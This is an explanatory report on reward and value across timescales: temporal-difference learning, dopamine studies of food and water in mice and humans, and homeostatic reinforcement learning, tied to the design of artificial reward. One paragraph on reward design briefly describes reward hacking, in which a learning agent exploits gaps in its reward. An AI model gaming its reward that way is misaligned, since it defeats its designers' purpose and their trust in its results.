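# Human reward on several timescales, and what it implies for the design of artificial reward

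## What reward, value and timescale mean here

Reward is the moment-by-moment signal that evolution or an engineer built a learning system to obtain more of. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists share the term through reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can improve by trial and error when its only feedback is a number for how well things are going. The textbook learner receives one such number at each moment. Human motivation looks less uniform. People want food and water, but they also want to find things out, and much of what they do follows from habits and preferences they acquired years earlier.

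A student is reading in a library at one o'clock. She has not eaten since breakfast and is hungry, but she is halfway through a chapter about a shipwreck and wants to know who survived. No exam will cover the chapter. She reads for another forty minutes, then walks to the canteen, passes five dishes she has never tried, and takes the lentil soup, as she does every day.

The soup gives her bodily reward, which depends on the state of the body. She is hungry now, but the same bowl would be worth little to her an hour after lunch. The chapter gives her information reward, which comes from novelty, resolving uncertainty or learning, apart from any use the information has. A student who reads for an exam may only want the mark, in which case information reward isn't needed to explain her reading. Her choice of soup shows a learned prior, a slowly acquired default, such as a habit, belief or preference,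 that biases choice before she weighs the current rewards.

The soup is the hardest part of the case to explain. She might take it out of habit, or because she correctly predicts that it will taste better than the rest, and watching her at the counter doesn't show which. To find out, an experimenter would have to change one influence and hold the others constant, for instance by feeding her soup until she wants no more and then seeing whether she still reaches for it.

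### From reward to value

In this report, a reward is a signal inside the learner, triggered by something such as a meal or a prize. In ordinary speech, the reward is the meal or prize itself. Researchers use the word in several ways. *Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine and energy expenditure, acknowledges this ambiguity and defines reward as "positively valenced outcome information", roughly the news that something turned out well. The definition used here is close to that one.

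A program that learns a video game receives the score separately from its other inputs, but an animal gets no such signal from its environment. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation like any other, and the brain has to work out what it is worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?*

Value is the learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The canteen door feeds nobody, yet it has high value for a hungry student because soup reliably follows it. To add up rewards that arrive at different times, the theory uses a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's worth is multiplied for each step of delay. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review of the neuroscience, gives the standard definition:

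$$V_t = E\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $E$ is the average over possible outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 when it is one step away and about 3.5 when it is ten steps away. With γ = 0, only the present reward counts.

No learner knows these values at the start. It could wait until every reward has arrived and then correct its prediction, but temporal-difference learning is quicker, because it corrects each prediction by means of the next one. The correction uses the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted:

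$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

$$V_t \leftarrow V_t + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The learning rate α sets what fraction of the error goes into the correction.

Suppose the student is new to the university, and her lunch consists of two situations, the canteen door and the counter. At the counter she gets soup worth 10, and the episode ends. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let both values start at zero. On Monday the door brings no reward and leads to a counter whose value is still 0, so the error at the door is 0. The error at the counter is 10 − 0 = 10, which raises the counter's value to 5. On Tuesday the door leads to a counter worth 5, so the error at the door is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the door's value rises to 2.25. The error at the counter falls to 10 − 5 = 5, which raises the counter's value to 7.5.

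After a few weeks the counter's value settles near 10 and the door's near 9, and an ordinary lunch produces almost no error. If the soup has run out, though, the error at the counter is 0 − 10 = −10, and the counter's value drops to 5. If she turns a corner on an unfamiliar route and unexpectedly comes upon the canteen door, the error at that moment is 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1, because after learning the positive error occurs at the earliest sign of soup rather than at the soup itself.

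Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded a similar shift in monkeys. The animals learned to press a lever when a light came on to get a drop of apple juice. Early in training, many of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fired in response to the juice. Later, many of them responded to the light instead, and when the experimenters added an instruction light one second earlier, the response moved to that. When a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, firing fell below its usual rate at about the time the juice would have come. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* adds that timing alone can produce an error. The neurons fire more when a reward comes earlier than predicted. If it is late, their firing drops at the expected moment and rises when the reward arrives.

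The match is close enough that many neuroscientists treat these bursts of dopamine as the brain's prediction error, but dopamine may also do other things. On a rival view, it governs how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. *Putting desire on a budget* tries to combine this view with the learning account. Feeding behaviour shows the need for such a mechanism. Juechems and Summerfield note that how fast an animal approaches food depends on how hungry it is, and that the speed adapts at once, whatever the animal's earlier training. A learner with only the update above, and no information about its own hunger, would have to relearn the value of food every time its stomach filled.

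### Four senses of "timescale"

The word "timescale" can refer to at least four different quantities. The common claim that bodily rewards are fast and habits are slow may be true, but its two halves often refer to different ones.

| Sense | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | How long after an act does the reward arrive? | Soup tastes good within a second or so; the mark for an essay comes weeks after the writing |
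| Horizon | How far into the future does value count rewards? | At a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, a meal ten minutes away keeps about 35% of its worth |
| Rate of change | How fast does the reward rule itself change? | Soup loses much of its appeal over one large bowl |
| Origin | Which process wrote the rule: evolution, a lifetime or the present moment? | A newborn's liking for sweetness comes from evolution, a taste for one canteen's soup from years of lunches, and an interest in one shipwreck from the page just read |

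The world and the body determine how long a reward is delayed, while the learner's horizon determines how much a delayed reward counts. A student with a very short horizon will not work for the essay mark, however large it is, because discounting removes almost all of its worth. A discount factor can be interpreted only when the length of a step is known, since 0.9 per second and 0.9 per day describe very different learners. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc*, a study of a brain circuit involved in reinforcement learning, includes a model that avoids steps because its horizon is given directly as a time, 0.7 seconds. In that model, a reward 0.7 seconds away counts for about 37% of its full worth, and a reward two seconds away for about 6%. These figures come from a setting in a model of one circuit and do not measure how far ahead people plan.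 A single learner may also use several discount factors at once.

The rate of change is harder to determine because it depends on where one draws the boundary between the learner and its environment. If reward is a function of food alone, the rule changes during every meal, but if hunger is also an input, the rule can stay fixed for life while only its inputs change. Two researchers can therefore agree about everything a person does and still disagree about whether her reward rule changed. Reinforcement learning theorists usually include hunger as an input and treat it as part of the environment. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for hunger but find it strained in other cases. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian, but it is odd to call nerves or moral convictions part of the outside world.

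Singh, Lewis and Barto observe in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning leaves the source and nature of rewards unspecified. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as the pressure that selects good reward functions. An evolved reward function is an inborn rule, shaped by natural selection, that turns bodily and sensory signals into reward.

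Each part of the student's lunch can be "fast" in one sense and "slow" in another. Her hunger changes within the hour, but the rule that makes food rewarding to a hungry animal is far older than she is. Her soup habit took years to form but acts the moment she reaches for a bowl. The shipwreck chapter satisfies her at once, although a taste for finding things out may have spread among her ancestors because of benefits that came much later.

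### The three parts as one objective

The three influences on the student fit into one line. She chooses so as to maximise discounted bodily reward, plus weighted information reward, minus a penalty for departing from a learned default:

$$J(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(r^{\text{body}}_t + w\,r^{\text{info}}_t - \lambda\,D_t(\pi,\pi_0)\right)\right]$$

π is her policy, the probabilities with which she picks each action in each situation, and $\pi_0$ is the default policy she has acquired. $D_t$ measures how far π is from $\pi_0$ in the situation at time $t$. The weight $w$ sets how much information counts relative to food, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the default.

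This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the terms and ignores the future for simplicity. At one o'clock, eating is worth 5 to her and reading the chapter is worth 8, so she reads. By twenty to two, she knows who survived, so the chapter's value has fallen to 2. Hunger has raised the value of eating to 9, and she goes to lunch. At the counter, she expects 8 from a curry and 7 from the soup, which is her default. If departing from the default lowers a dish's value by 2, the curry is worth 6 and she takes the soup. If λ is zero, that penalty disappears and she takes the curry.

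The formula is a summary whose parts come from separate literatures on appetite, curiosity and habit, and no single theory supplies all of it. It is also easy to overfit, because someone free to choose $w$ and λ can make it match nearly any choice of lunch. It is useful only where an experiment can change one term without changing the others.

Some researchers reject the division. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a conference poster, starts from the widely accepted view that people learn values through multiple systems. If those systems use different reward functions, people have no single reward function, and if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice, they may have none at all. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude on evolutionary grounds that intrinsic reward, for things done for their own sake, and extrinsic reward, which comes from outside,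 lie on a continuum with no hard and fast features separating them.

Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, go further and rank the terms. The top level is a single permanent objective, which in their preferred version is to keep the variety of future actions and situations as large as possible. The next level is temporary drives such as thirst, and the lowest is goals, such as walking to one of two wells. On this account, water is only a means of keeping options open, because an animal that dies of thirst has none left. Their formal objective is a discounted sum like the one above, but with no bodily term. It adds up how unpredictable the agent's own actions are and, with a weight, how unpredictable their results are. In a simulation, a four-legged virtual "ant" with this objective walked, jumped and spun, whereas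 an ant rewarded for speed to the right ended up only running to the right.

The two pictures are mathematically closer than their descriptions suggest. If the default gives every available action the same probability, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, then $D$ equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the policy's entropy, or unpredictability. A penalty for leaving the default is therefore equivalent, up to a constant, to a bonus for acting unpredictably. The two pictures disagree when the number of available actions changes, because the logarithm is then no longer constant. Moreno-Bote and colleagues rely on that number falling to one at death and derive thirst from the fall, whereas the three-part formula includes thirst directly.

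Their evidence includes rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish that keep moving although every place is equally rewarding and prey is close by. Such findings are strong evidence against bodily reward as the only motive. They help much less in deciding between a single top-level objective and a plain sum, because a sum with a large enough information term would also lead a well-fed rat to explore the maze.

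People who build artificial agents have to write the agent's reward or train another system to supply it, and writing it is harder than it sounds. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine an engineer who rewards a robot for each clean, unbroken dish, then gives extra weight to delicate glasses and heavy pots, then adds rewards for low energy use and little noise. The engineer has to guess every weight, and the guesses no longer fit when the robot moves to a student canteen that has no delicate glasses. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. An agent that learns well will also find any gap the designer left, and may earn high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. This is called reward hacking.

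Engineers have already borrowed ideas about reward from psychology. According to Juechems and Summerfield, adding a reward for curiosity or for control over the surroundings often makes artificial agents learn faster and behave more steadily, though in most reports the added terms only supplement a hand-written reward. The AI alignment essay *we need a field of reward function design* lists the curiosity drive as one of many ideas that such a field should contain, and raises the question of what others have yet to be invented. People are the obvious place to look for candidates because they are the best-studied general learners that start life with rewards nobody wrote for them.

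## Food and water: bodily reward that arrives in stages

Food is rewarding at once because it tastes good, but it does the body little good until its nutrients reach the gut. Water likewise does little good until it passes into the blood. By then, the animal may have stopped eating or drinking. It needs taste to judge food during the meal, and it needs the later effects to tell a nourishing meal from a sweet one with little nutrition.

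### Two waves of dopamine in thirsty mice

In mice, dopamine neurons respond both to the taste of a drink and to its later effects. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, kept mice without water overnight and then let them drink freely for five minutes. Through a thin lens implanted in the brain, they recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain. While the mice drank, 22% of the neurons became more active in time with the licking. About ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was already gone, 39% became active.

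Swallowed water takes roughly ten minutes to enter a mouse's blood, which matches the timing of the second wave but doesn't prove that rehydration caused it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with water salty enough to dehydrate a mouse, which mice will drink if they have never encountered it before. The mice drank about as much of it as of plain water, and their neurons responded during licking, but no second wave followed. Next, the researchers pumped plain water directly into the stomach. About 14 minutes after the pump started, a similar share of neurons became active as after ordinary drinking, and they stayed active for half an hour. Salt water pumped in the same way reduced activity overall.

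The neurons followed the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood. Their activity rose when injected water diluted the blood and fell when injected salt made it more concentrated. Injected substances that lower blood volume or blood pressure, both of which also influence thirst, had much smaller effects.

Food produced a different pattern. When Grove and colleagues pumped Ensure, a liquid meal, into the stomach, 10% of the neurons became active during the infusion and 13% afterwards. A neuron's response to water in the stomach did not predict its response to food there. The researchers also measured dopamine at seven brain sites with a fluorescent sensor, and found that the main sites of release changed as food or water moved through the body.

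| Stage | Time | Where dopamine rose for water | Where dopamine rose for liquid food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | Within seconds of licking | Many sites, including the nucleus accumbens | Many sites, including the nucleus accumbens |
| Gut | First 12 minutes of a stomach infusion | Several sites, but not the nucleus accumbens | Mainly the basolateral amygdala |
| Blood | From about 12 minutes after the infusion starts | The ventral tegmental area itself and the dorsal striatum | Mainly the basolateral amygdala |

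The nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum are parts of the striatum, the best-known target of dopamine neurons. The basolateral amygdala lies outside the striatum and contributes to several kinds of learning by association.

The second wave is hard to explain if dopamine signals only prediction errors. An adult mouse has drunk water all its life, so the taste of water should already predict rehydration, and the error ten minutes later should be close to zero. This suggests that the wave is more like the reward itself than an error. But a prediction made ten minutes ahead may be too imprecise in its timing to cancel the response, so the recordings don't rule out a prediction error.

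### Learning from what happens after swallowing

Grove and colleagues tested whether a late burst of dopamine affects what a mouse chooses to drink the next day. To separate the taste of a drink from its effect on the body, they offered mice two drinks sweetened with saccharin, one grape and one lemon-lime. Each lick triggered a small infusion into the stomach, of water for one drink and an equal amount of salt water for the other. Only the drink paired with water was rehydrating, and a mouse could not tell which one that was by taste. The researchers swapped the flavours between groups, so a general liking for grape could not explain the result.

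After three one-hour sessions with each drink, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water, even in a test without infusions. Dopamine release while they drank had also changed, in both the nucleus accumbens and the basolateral amygdala. Because the other drink was mildly dehydrating, some of the preference may have come from learning to avoid the salt.

In another version, the mice could drink only during the first ten minutes of each hour-long session. The researchers then removed the drink and used light to silence the dopamine neurons for the rest of the hour. These mice formed no preference, while control mice, whose neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein, did. The silencing could not have changed how the drink tasted or how much the mice drank in that session, so the learning depended on dopamine activity after the mice finished drinking.

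Silencing the neurons after both drinks could have removed the learning signal, or it could have acted as a negative prediction error and lowered the value of both drinks by the same amount. Either would leave a mouse with no reason to prefer one bottle to the other.

The same laboratory has since extended the method to food. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues gave mice one flavour with infusions of glucose and another with infusions of water (*A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, preprint, November 2025 version, not peer reviewed). In control mice, preference for the glucose flavour rose from 35% to 81% of licks. In mice whose dopamine neurons the researchers silenced during training, preference did not change reliably (48% before, 53% after).

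The silenced mice ate as much of a familiar food as before, so they had not simply lost their appetite. They also learned normally to avoid a flavour that preceded an injection of lithium chloride, which makes mice feel ill, so a general failure of taste or memory is unlikely. Dopamine neurons seem necessary for learning that a flavour brings nutrients, but not for learning that it brings sickness.

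In the preprint, the researchers also tried to replace the nutrients with artificial stimulation. Whenever a mouse licked one of two calorie-free drinks, they waited 20 seconds and then used light to activate dopamine fibres in a chosen part of the brain. Stimulation in the front part of the basolateral amygdala was enough to make mice prefer that drink's flavour. Yet mice would not press a lever to get the same stimulation, and it did not make them eat more. Stimulation in the nucleus accumbens increased feeding but did not produce a flavour preference.

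This result doesn't fit neatly with the definition of reward as a signal that the learner is built to obtain more of. Mice did not work for dopamine in the front of the basolateral amygdala, but the dopamine changed what they later wanted to drink. This dopamine is better described as a signal that updates the value of a flavour. Seeing dopamine released after a meal is therefore not enough to conclude that the animal is experiencing something it would seek out.

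In a pilot experiment, Grove and colleagues let mice drink for ten minutes and began the glucose infusion only after the licking had stopped. The mice formed no preference, which suggests that the flavour and the nutrient signal have to overlap. Dopamine in the relevant part of the amygdala began to rise about 48 seconds after liquid food entered the stomach, so the two would usually overlap in an ordinary meal, which lasts longer.

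The pilot may be compatible with the water experiment, even though dopamine activity after drinking was essential there. In the water experiment, the infusions took place during licking and only the change in the blood came later, so signals from the stomach may have linked the flavour to that change. The brain may also have different timing rules for water and for nutrients, but a pilot is weak evidence for either rule.

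### Milkshakes and human dopamine

These experiments require implanted lenses and light-sensitive proteins, so researchers can't repeat them in healthy volunteers. They can instead estimate dopamine release in people with positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that follows a radioactive tracer. The tracer raclopride binds to some of the same receptors as dopamine, so when neurons release more dopamine, fewer receptors are free and less raclopride binds.

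The usual version of this method compares average binding between two conditions, and it needs a large, lasting release of dopamine to show a difference. In *Time-dependent assessment of stimulus-evoked regional dopamine release* (2019), Lippert, Cremer and colleagues proposed measuring how much the tracer signal changes from minute to minute. They theorized that very brief releases of dopamine leave slower fluctuations in the fluid around the cells that a scanner can detect. They tested the approach in mice by artificially activating dopamine neurons and comparing the scans with direct chemical recordings. Because the measure squares each change before averaging, it shows how much the signal changed but not in which direction.

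Thanarajah, Backes and colleagues (2019), in *Food Intake Recruits Orosensory and Post-ingestive Dopaminergic Circuits to Affect Eating Desire*, used the new method on people who drank a milkshake. According to the later mouse preprint, the data set covers thirteen healthy men. Each man was scanned twice after an overnight fast, once with the milkshake and once with a tasteless, calorie-free drink. Thanarajah and colleagues found an immediate and a delayed release of dopamine, in different brain regions. A reanalysis in the preprint places the later peak five to ten minutes after the men stopped drinking.

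*Doped by food* (Max Planck Institute for Metabolism Research, 2019) reports that participants who craved the milkshake more released more dopamine at the first taste and less when the drink reached the stomach. Thanarajah and colleagues suspect that the early release suppresses the later one, but their evidence is a correlation in a small group. Heiko Backes, one of the researchers, has suggested that people keep eating until they have released enough dopamine, though *Your Brain Rewards You Twice Per Meal* (Neuroscience News) reports that he said this still needed testing.

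A larger study found no delayed response on average. In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2025) scanned 50 young, healthy adults with body mass indexes from 20 to 45 to test whether foods high in fat and sugar affect the brain as addictive drugs do. Average binding did not change significantly after the milkshake, either in the striatum as a whole (p = 0.62) or in any part of it. The response varied greatly between people, and neither body mass index nor body fat explained the variation.

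A sample of 50 deserves more weight than a sample of 13, but the studies measured different things at different times. Darcey and colleagues started their scan 30 minutes after participants began to drink, so it could not capture the response to taste and may have missed a short response from the gut. In their 2024 preprint, they argue that they are unlikely to have missed a gut response, because nutrient infusions in rodents can raise dopamine in the striatum for hours. But Grove and colleagues found little or no such rise in the striatum of their mice.

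The two methods can also produce different results from the same dopamine release. A few short bursts could make the tracer signal fluctuate while leaving its average over an hour almost unchanged. Darcey and colleagues' preprint puts the drop in average binding after stimulant drugs at about 10 to 20%, while repeated scans of the same person differ by about 6% anyway. Their null result is therefore good evidence against a response as large as that to stimulants, but weak evidence against a small one.

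The control conditions also differ. Thanarajah and colleagues compared the milkshake with a tasteless drink. Darcey and colleagues compared scans from before and after the milkshake. PsyPost's *A popular theory about ultra processed foods and dopamine* reports that they acknowledged having no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the milkshake from that of lying in a scanner for the second time that day.

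Other human results don't resolve the conflict. In a pilot study of eleven people, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023) found a response in the striatum. Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive results in such small samples may be statistical accidents. In the mouse preprint, Grove and colleagues reanalysed the scans of the thirteen men and found delayed release in the front of the left basolateral amygdala, close to where they had found it in mice. Darcey and colleagues' analysis of the striatum would not have covered this area. Grove and colleagues also scanned 38 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and saw more activity there after a glucose drink. But fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, so it cannot show that dopamine caused the activity, and the finding from the thirteen men still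 needs to be tested in a new sample.

The conflicting findings do not affect the evidence for an immediate response to taste, because Darcey and colleagues did not measure that response. The delayed response in people is plausible, but the evidence for its timing comes from one small data set and a new method. None of these studies tested whether the delayed response changes what people later choose to eat or drink, and the evidence that it does comes from mice.

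### Taste as a prediction

In reinforcement learning terms, much of the pleasure of drinking water may be value, a prediction of later reward, rather than the final reward itself. Grove and colleagues describe the taste of water as a cue that predicts a later change in the body. Some of these predictions are inborn and others are learned, and both kinds can be wrong. Mice that have never tasted strong salt water will drink it, but they can learn to avoid it after a single experience.

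A simple version of the learning rule shows how a later result could correct the taste. Let $V$ be the value of a flavour and $B$ the total benefit that the body gets from the drink:

$$V(\text{flavour}) \leftarrow V(\text{flavour}) + \alpha\,[B - V(\text{flavour})]$$

Suppose grape comes with water, for which $B$ is 8, and lemon-lime comes with salt water, for which $B$ is −2. Both flavours start with a value of 0, and α is 0.5. Over three sessions, grape's value rises to 4, 6 and 7, and lemon-lime's falls to −1, −1.5 and −1.75. If the correction never arrives, both stay at 0 and the mouse has no preference. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Grove and colleagues found.

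The rule doesn't explain how the brain credits the flavour rather than something more recent. In the ten minutes before its blood changes, a mouse may have groomed itself, explored a corner and slept. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would first update the value of whatever situation came just before the reward. Discounting adds to the problem, because a learner with a horizon of a few seconds would give almost no weight to a reward ten minutes away.

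Part of the answer seems to be that the brain considers only some possible causes. Grove and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which animals learned to lick a flavoured drink to get nutrients pumped into the stomach, but did not learn to press a lever for the same infusion. Favouring flavours rules out most of what the animal did between tasting the drink and receiving the later signal, and it will usually pick the right cause, since food normally enters through the mouth. It is still unknown how the brain keeps the flavour available until that signal arrives.

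Correction also works when the fast signal is missing. Scientific American describes mice with a mutation that left them indifferent to the sweetness of sugar. After six days of alternating access to sugar water and plain water, they too drank more of the sugar water, apparently because of its calories. Sucralose is the reverse case, since it tastes sweet but has no calories. When Grove and colleagues recorded from the amygdala, the response to licking sucralose weakened over a single session, while the response to sugar held steady. Predictions about food can also change over weeks. In *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing* (Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues, 2023), a daily fatty, sweet snack lowered people's preference for low-fat food.

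An early prediction helps an animal stop eating or drinking as well as start. A thirsty mouse can drink a lot in five minutes, but its blood takes about ten minutes to respond. If its thirst ended only when its blood responded, it would drink for several minutes too long. According to *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food*, different brain systems respond to taste at the same time, some keeping a meal going and others helping to end it.

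The delayed dopamine response to water in the stomach also depends on need, and was smaller in mice that had not been thirsty beforehand. When Grove and colleagues artificially activated thirst neurons in mice that had drunk enough, the dopamine neurons hardly reacted until water arrived. They then responded more strongly than usual, much as they would in a dehydrated mouse. Thirst therefore seems to set how much a given amount of water is worth. Models of homeostatic reward express this dependence as movement towards a set point.

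## Agents rewarded for keeping internal variables in balance

Homeostasis is how the body keeps internal conditions, such as temperature, blood sugar and hydration, within narrow limits. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn actions that relieve a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function for reinforcement learners. In their theory, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it moves the body closer to its set point, so the value of food or water depends on the body's current state.

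### From drive to reward

Suppose the body regulates $N$ variables. Let $h_{i,t}$ be the level of variable $i$ at time $t$, $h_i^*$ its set point, and $H_t$ the full list of levels. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as the distance of the body from its set points:

$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

Homeostatic reward is the fall in drive from one moment to the next:

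$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply drive rises with need. If both are 2, drive is straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$, so each further unit of deficit adds more to drive than the last.

If an animal regulates only water and food, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and is 3 units short of water and 2 units short of food, its drive is $\sqrt{3^4 + 2^4} = \sqrt{97}$, or about 9.85. One drink supplies one unit of water and lowers the drive to $\sqrt{2^4 + 2^4}$, or about 5.66. The reward is the difference, about 4.19. The table continues the calculation for further drinks, and its last column repeats it for an animal that is thirsty but not hungry.

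| Water deficit before the drink | Drive when 2 units short of food | Reward from the drink | Reward from the same drink with no food deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.85 | 4.19 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 1.53 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.12 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0 | 4.00 | −0.12 | −1 |

The drinks are identical, but each is worth less than the one before, and the fourth is a punishment because it takes the animal past its set point. Hunger also lowers the worth of the early drinks, and thirst lowers the worth of food. A meal that supplies one unit is worth 0.79 before the first drink and 3 after the third. An animal that takes the larger reward each time will start with water and later switch to food, without a separate rule for switching.

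A learner can adjust to such changes at once if it predicts what an action will deliver and then calculates the reward from its current state.

### Why maximizing this reward keeps the body stable

Write $D_t$ for the drive at time $t$. The discounted sum of homeostatic rewards is

$$G = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after the first appears twice. $D_1$ is subtracted in the first bracket and added back in the second, but with the smaller weight γ, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. In the same way, $D_2$ leaves $-\gamma(1-\gamma)D_2$. If the drive stays within some limit, the whole sum becomes

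$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\right)$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, the drive it starts with, so it can raise $G$ only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. The policy that collects the most reward is therefore also the one that keeps the body closest to its set points.

Keramati and Gutkin proved this for paths that end at the set point. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives a version for a run that stops anywhere after $T$ steps. In this version, the sum of later drives stops at $D_{T-1}$, and a final term, $\gamma^{T-1}D_T$, is subtracted from the total. The agent would lose exactly this amount by staying at drive $D_T$ forever, so its total reward is the same whether it dies at that drive or lives on at it.

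With discounting, the thirsty but well-fed animal earns more reward by drinking right away than by waiting. If it takes one drink per step, its drive falls from 9 to 4, 1 and 0. If it waits one step, its deficit grows to 4 units and its drive to 16, and two double drinks then bring the drive down to 4 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the first path earns 8.51 and the second 7.04. Without discounting (γ = 1), both earn 9.

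Without discounting, the factor $1-\gamma$ is zero and total reward depends only on where the path starts and ends. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk between two fixed points on a hill, where the net change in height is the same whatever the route. An animal could let its temperature swing close to a lethal level and back without losing any reward overall. They conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, but this follows only if the brain rewards changes in drive. A learner whose reward at each moment was minus the drive would avoid the dangerous swing without discounting.

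Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out a connection with reward shaping, the engineering practice of adding extra rewards for progress. Homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) - (1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$$

The first part is a standard shaping reward, which can speed up learning but does not change which policy is best. The second part is a penalty for being away from the set point, and it alone determines the best policy. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at each step is a hundredth of the drive, so most of what the learner receives from moment to moment is the shaping reward.

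### What the theory explains in animals

With $n > m > 1$, the theory reproduces several known patterns. Rats work harder for larger portions of food, and harder for the same portion when they are hungrier. Needs also compete, as in the table. Calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The theory also predicts that animals avoid risk. One certain drink is worth 5 to the thirsty but well-fed animal, while an even chance of two drinks or none is worth 4. These matches are modest evidence for the theory, because Keramati and Gutkin knew the patterns when they chose the exponents.

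Hull's theory could not explain anticipation. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each preceded by a distinctive cue. The temperature drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in response to the cue, when they had no deficit to correct.

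Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. After the cue, it could start warming itself or do nothing. Warming itself caused a small deviation early but avoided a larger one later, which reduced the total deviation over the following hours. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn voluntary actions of this kind, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. A rival theory, predictive homeostasis, treats such responses as reflexes.

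The theory also has to explain why thirsty animals work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. In a 1969 experiment, animals that received water by mouth learned to peck a new key, then stopped as their thirst faded. Animals that received the same amount through a stomach tube never learned to peck it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward from a drink's expected effect, which it estimates from taste. Water that the animal can't taste has an estimated effect of zero and so brings no reward, though it still quenches thirst.

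When Keramati and Gutkin wrote, the known dopamine response to food was immediate, which fitted an account based on taste alone. Grove and colleagues later found a delayed wave in mice, which is harder to fit. The theory could treat this wave as a signal that corrects the estimate, but Keramati and Gutkin's simulations of water in the mouth and water in the stomach include no such correction. They set the estimate to the true amount in the first case and to zero in the second.

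To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of the animal's need. If drive is the square of the deficit and each portion supplies $K$ units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/2K$. Suppose the drink in the table's last column is sweet and carries a bonus of 2. The fourth drink then gives a reward of −1 + 2 = 1, so the animal takes it and ends up one unit above its real set point. The calculation shows how a constant bonus would lead to steady overeating, but it doesn't explain the size of the bonus, which Keramati and Gutkin choose.

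Some of the theory's predictions could distinguish it from simpler models that multiply reward by hunger. In those models, a larger portion is always worth more, whereas under homeostatic reward, a portion's value rises with its size until it overshoots the set point, then falls. The theory also predicts that animals should prefer a helpful outcome followed by a harmful one to the same outcomes in reverse order.

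### Set points and the exchange rate between needs

Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points as fixed and suggest that evolution shaped them, along with the exponents. Some researchers doubt that the body stores set points at all. They argue that body weight, for example, settles wherever the processes that raise it balance the processes that lower it. Keramati and Gutkin reply that a drive function can describe any such balance if its minimum is the settling point. The two accounts are then equivalent under a given set of conditions, but they can differ when conditions change. If the food supply improves, a settling point may move, while an animal with a true set point would tend to return to its old weight.

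Set points may also shift within a lifetime. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that drug tolerance and obesity might involve set points that adapt to experience, but they leave this for future work. A variable can also depart from its set point without the set point changing. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which a higher temperature helps the body clear an infection. An agent that looks far enough ahead could accept the higher temperature for a while because doing so reduces the total deviation over time.

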